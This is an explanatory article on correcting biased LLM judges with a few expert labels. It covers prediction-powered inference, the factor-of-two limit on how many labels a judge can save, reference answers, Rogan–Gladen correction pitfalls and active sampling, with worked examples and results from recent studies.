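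### Correcting a judge with a few gold labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a method for removing judge bias without knowing what causes it. The evaluator has the judge assess a large number of answers and has experts assess a small random sample of them as well. Suppose a bank's AI judge approves 88% of 10,000 replies. On a separate random sample of 500, the judge approves 86% and the bank's experts approve 79%. The judge is therefore about 7 points too generous, and the corrected estimate is 88 − 7, or 81%. In general,

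estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (expert's verdict − judge's verdict) on the labelled set

The estimate is unbiased because the average difference between expert and judge is the judge's bias with its sign reversed, so adding it cancels the bias. This works whether the bias comes from length, position or self-preference. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), it holds for samples of any size. But it requires the labelled replies to come from the same mix as the rest.

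The experts' labels alone give 79%. PPI raises the estimate to 81% because the judge rated the 500 labelled replies slightly lower than the other 10,000, which suggests the labelled batch was slightly worse. Any gain in precision comes from this adjustment. If the judge's verdicts are nearly unrelated to the experts', the adjustment mostly adds noise, and plain PPI can be less precise than ignoring the judge. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the adjustment a weight λ. In the example, the estimate becomes 79 + λ × (88 − 86), and the best λ is larger when the judge's verdicts correlate more strongly with the experts'.

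With the best weight, the number of labels that an evaluator effectively has grows by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can do better with the same randomly chosen data.

| Correlation ρ | ρ² | Largest possible factor | 500 labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
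| 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.10 | 549 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.56 | 781 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.26 | 2,632 |

For a model with a true score of 80%, going from 500 labels to the equivalent of 781 narrows the margin of error from 3.5 points to 2.8. Reaching 781 would take unlimited judge verdicts. With 500 extra verdicts, the labels are equivalent to 610, and with 10,000 they are equivalent to 761, so running the judge more soon adds little. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, where its simulations showed about a 1.5-fold gain.

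### Why the labels are at most doubled

Suppose a new model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades those answers with at most 90% accuracy. The judge then makes at least 10 mistakes. If it rejects 6 of the model's 10 wrong answers, it accepts the other 4, so at least 6 of its mistakes must be rejections of right answers. However many wrong answers it rejects, it must reject at least as many right ones, so at least half of its rejections are mistaken.

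If the judge rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, ρ² is at most the share of its rejections that are justified. That share is at most one half, so ρ² is at most one half and 1 / (1 − ρ²) is at most 2. Dorner and colleagues prove the same limit with a longer argument that also covers judges that reject right answers more often than wrong ones.

Even in the best case, the factor is usually below 2. If the judge above catches all 10 wrong answers and rejects 10 right ones, ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. The factor approaches 2 only as the model approaches a perfect score. For a judge that approves every mistake, like the one in the yes-or-no example, the factor can never exceed 1.125, and with the numbers in that example it is 1.009. PPI would remove the bias and restore the correct ranking, but the judge's verdicts would add the equivalent of only 5 labels to the experts' 500.

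A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving either. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a judge approves 95% of its answers at random. The judge has no bias and agrees with the truth 90.5% of the time, but it saves nothing because its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right.

### Savings measured on MMLU and MT-Bench

Dorner and colleagues graded one model's MMLU answers using another model's answers as the key. They measured how strongly the resulting scores correlated, question by question, with scores from the real answer key, and used this to calculate the largest possible factor. It was below two, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. On TruthfulQA, it was below two even when the strongest model in the experiment judged the weakest.

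They also tried replacing the judge's yes-or-no verdict with the probability it gave to the model's answer. This helped with every model. Llama 3.1 405B still had a factor below two when judging the stronger Claude 3.5, but slightly above two for Llama 3 70B. For PPI, they proved a version of the limit that covers these graded verdicts.

"Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier" compares GPT-4's choices on MT-Bench with the majority choices of experts, leaving out ties. The factor by which GPT-4's judgments reduced the need for human labels came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. The paper's proof of this limit only partly explains the result, because it assumes that the evaluated model's true score is at least as high as the judge's accuracy. On MT-Bench the true score is the win rate, so the assumption fails for an average model, which wins 50% of its comparisons,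 while GPT-4 agrees with people 85% of the time. Human disagreement is a better explanation. If wins and losses are equally common and the judge's mistakes fall evenly on both, the correlation ρ between the judge's choices and the experts' equals 2 × agreement − 1, so 85% agreement gives a ρ of 0.70 and a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), or 1.96.

A stronger judge still can't fully predict votes that are partly arbitrary. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. Under the same assumptions, asking GPT-5.2 first would reduce the number of human votes an evaluator needs by a factor of only 1.16.

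The models in the 2024 experiments are old, but the limit is a mathematical result and doesn't depend on them. Whether its premises hold can change.

### When checking is easier than solving

The factor of two applies when the judge is no better at judging answers than the model is at producing them. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, Dorner and colleagues' limit for PPI rises to 2/ε. For the model that is right on 90 of 100 questions, a judge that catches all 10 wrong answers and rejects only 2 right ones has ε = 0.2, so the limit is 10. The actual factor is 5.4, so 500 labels with the judge would be as useful as 2,700 without it.

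Whether a judge can be that much better depends on the task. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, start from the assumption that a judge without a reference answer has to solve the question itself and then see whether the model's answer matches its own. If the judge solves a share c of the questions and each has k possible answers, the chance that it scores a right answer above a wrong one is at most

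½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

counting a tie as half. With four options and a judge that solves 25% of the questions, this is 50%, the same as guessing.

The models mostly judged answers better where they could solve more of the problems themselves. DeepSeek's V4-flash solved 73% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA and ranked the right answer above the wrong one 76% of the time. On research mathematics, it solved 8% of the problems and ranked the right answer higher 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, though it ran out of space on most of the problems. Claude Sonnet solved 27% of the mathematics problems and ranked the right answer higher 49% of the time. On factual questions, Sonnet's judging score fell from 86% to 74% when the researchers compared only answers to the same question, because part of its apparent skill had been recognising easy questions, which more often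 have right answers.

The one exception was Claude Haiku on GPQA, where it scored 79% as a judge, although its ability to solve the questions should have limited it to 69%. Chen and colleagues could not separate answers to the same question on GPQA, so the 79% may be inflated. Haiku may also have learned something from the reasoning it was judging, which would be a small example of checking being easier than solving.

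The assumption that a judge must solve the question again is too pessimistic for some tasks, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A judge can reject an answer because its units are wrong, or because one step of a proof doesn't follow, without being able to produce the right answer. The extreme case is a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. It can check a proof that no human or model judge could have found, even though it can't find proofs itself. But it doesn't check that the formal statement matches the intended question, and few tasks outside mathematics and software can be stated formally. Tests for computer code are weaker checks, as METR's study of maintainers showed. Judges that use tools such as search fall between these mechanical checks and judges that work without tools.

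### What a reference answer changes

A reference answer also makes judging easier than solving. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, gave the verified answer and a worked solution to its judge but not to the models being tested. A second judge with the same material agreed with the first on 97.6% of 2,634 responses.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, judges that were not given the official answer could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out themselves. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, removing it shrank the spread between the models' scores to about a third of its former size. The judge's reasoning effort also began to matter, which it had not when the prompt included the official answer. No human graded the answers, so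 the study measures how consistent the scores were and how well they separated the models, not whether they were right.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared AI grades with human ones on school and textbook questions. Seeing the official solution reduced GPT-5.2's average error from 13.1% of the marks to 8.3%, and Claude's from 12.0% to 6.5%. Individual human markers differed from the majority by 5.1%. When given a deliberately false solution, every judge did worse than with none, and some gave nearly zero marks to correct answers that did not match it.

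A judge that relies on a reference answer inherits its faults. References for open questions are often incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), people found 26 answers factually correct that were wrong according to the references. AI judges that saw only the references gave these answers an average of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that received relevant facts from a search gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Matches with a reference were far more trustworthy than mismatches. Out of 624 answers, one kind of judge wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66.

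The premise behind the factor of two no longer holds when the judge has a correct reference, because the judge can then be right where the model is wrong. But the reference is itself a kind of gold label that an expert has to write. It reduces expert work because one reference can be used for every model that answers the question, while an expert's verdict on a free-text reply applies only to that reply. On problems that are hard even for experts, the reference may be the weakest part of the evaluation, as it was for the physicists whose solutions GPT-6 Astra corrected.

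### The danger of sharing one correction between models

PPI needs new labels for every new model, because it measures the judge's errors on that model's own answers. An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, seems to avoid this cost. It comes from a 1978 paper on screening tests and is the calculation already mentioned for lenient judges, which works back from the judge's two rates to the true score:

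b = (judge's score + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

An evaluator could measure p and q once, on an old model's answers, and reuse them for every later model. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when the judge's error rates differ between the two models being compared. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where the true scores are known. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

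| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration each | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. When both models have the same p and q, the correction divides the gap between their uncorrected scores by J. The uncorrected gap was −12.7 points and Mistral's J on Qwen's answers was 0.38, so the corrected gap was about −33. Because the uncorrected gap already had the wrong sign, dividing it by J made the error larger.

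It got the direction wrong because the judge was much worse at judging Gemma, with a J of 0.09. Separate calibrations removed the confident error, but dividing by a number so close to zero produced an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead threefold. An unbiased method is right on average over many possible samples of labels, but a single sample can still mislead, especially with a judge this poor.

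Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. In biology, the difference was clearly not zero, so an evaluator who checked would have had advance warning. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were practically tied. An interval that includes zero is therefore not enough to justify sharing a correction when the models are close. The check also requires labels on both models' answers, which reduces the amount of labeling that sharing avoids.

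### Accepting some bias, and choosing what to label

The limit of 1 / (1 − ρ²) applies to unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a little bias in return for less noise. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the combination of failure rate and judge error rates that best explains all the human and AI verdicts. It only considers judge error rates within a range that the labelled answers make plausible. For example, if experts marked 40 replies as failures and the judge caught 30 of them, the method would allow a detection rate between about 66% and 81%. The range narrows as the number of labels grows.

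The average squared error, which combines bias and noise, was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++ and similar methods on a set of toxic comments and a set of unsafe chatbot replies. When the answers were also split into groups by the judge's confidence and each group was estimated separately, the error was up to about 30% lower than with the best rival method. If the error were all noise, those reductions would be equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels.

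The gains were largest when labels were scarce. A range that excludes the judge's true error rates biases the estimate, and adding labels reduces the noise without removing that bias. When failures are rare, as they are for most modern models, an accurate estimate depends mainly on getting the false-alarm rate right. The main tests were also fairly easy for the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, because the replies came from Alpaca 7B, a far smaller and older model. The results therefore don't show how much the method would help when a model is better than its judge.

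The limit also assumes random sampling, but evaluators can sample in other ways. Dorner and colleagues tested one alternative by treating each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some of them. The factor stayed below two in every subject when GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude or Llama 3.1 405B, but it exceeded two in 6 of the 57 when Claude judged GPT-4.

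Selecting the questions instead of sampling them at random also reduces the number of labels needed. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a smaller Qwen model to pick the questions expected to be most informative about a larger one. On a corrected version of MMLU, 144 labels chosen this way gave the same precision as 200 chosen at random. The evaluator has to weight the results because the chosen questions are not typical. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly assigns more human ratings to the kinds of answer for which the judge predicts those ratings poorly. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes how to divide a budget among judges with different prices, relying mostly on cheap ones when money is short.

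Platforms that rank models often choose the next pair to compare based on earlier votes, but most versions of PPI assume that the choice doesn't depend on those votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to this case. For simpler studies, *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends first using the judge's scores to organise the human sample, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify their full cost.
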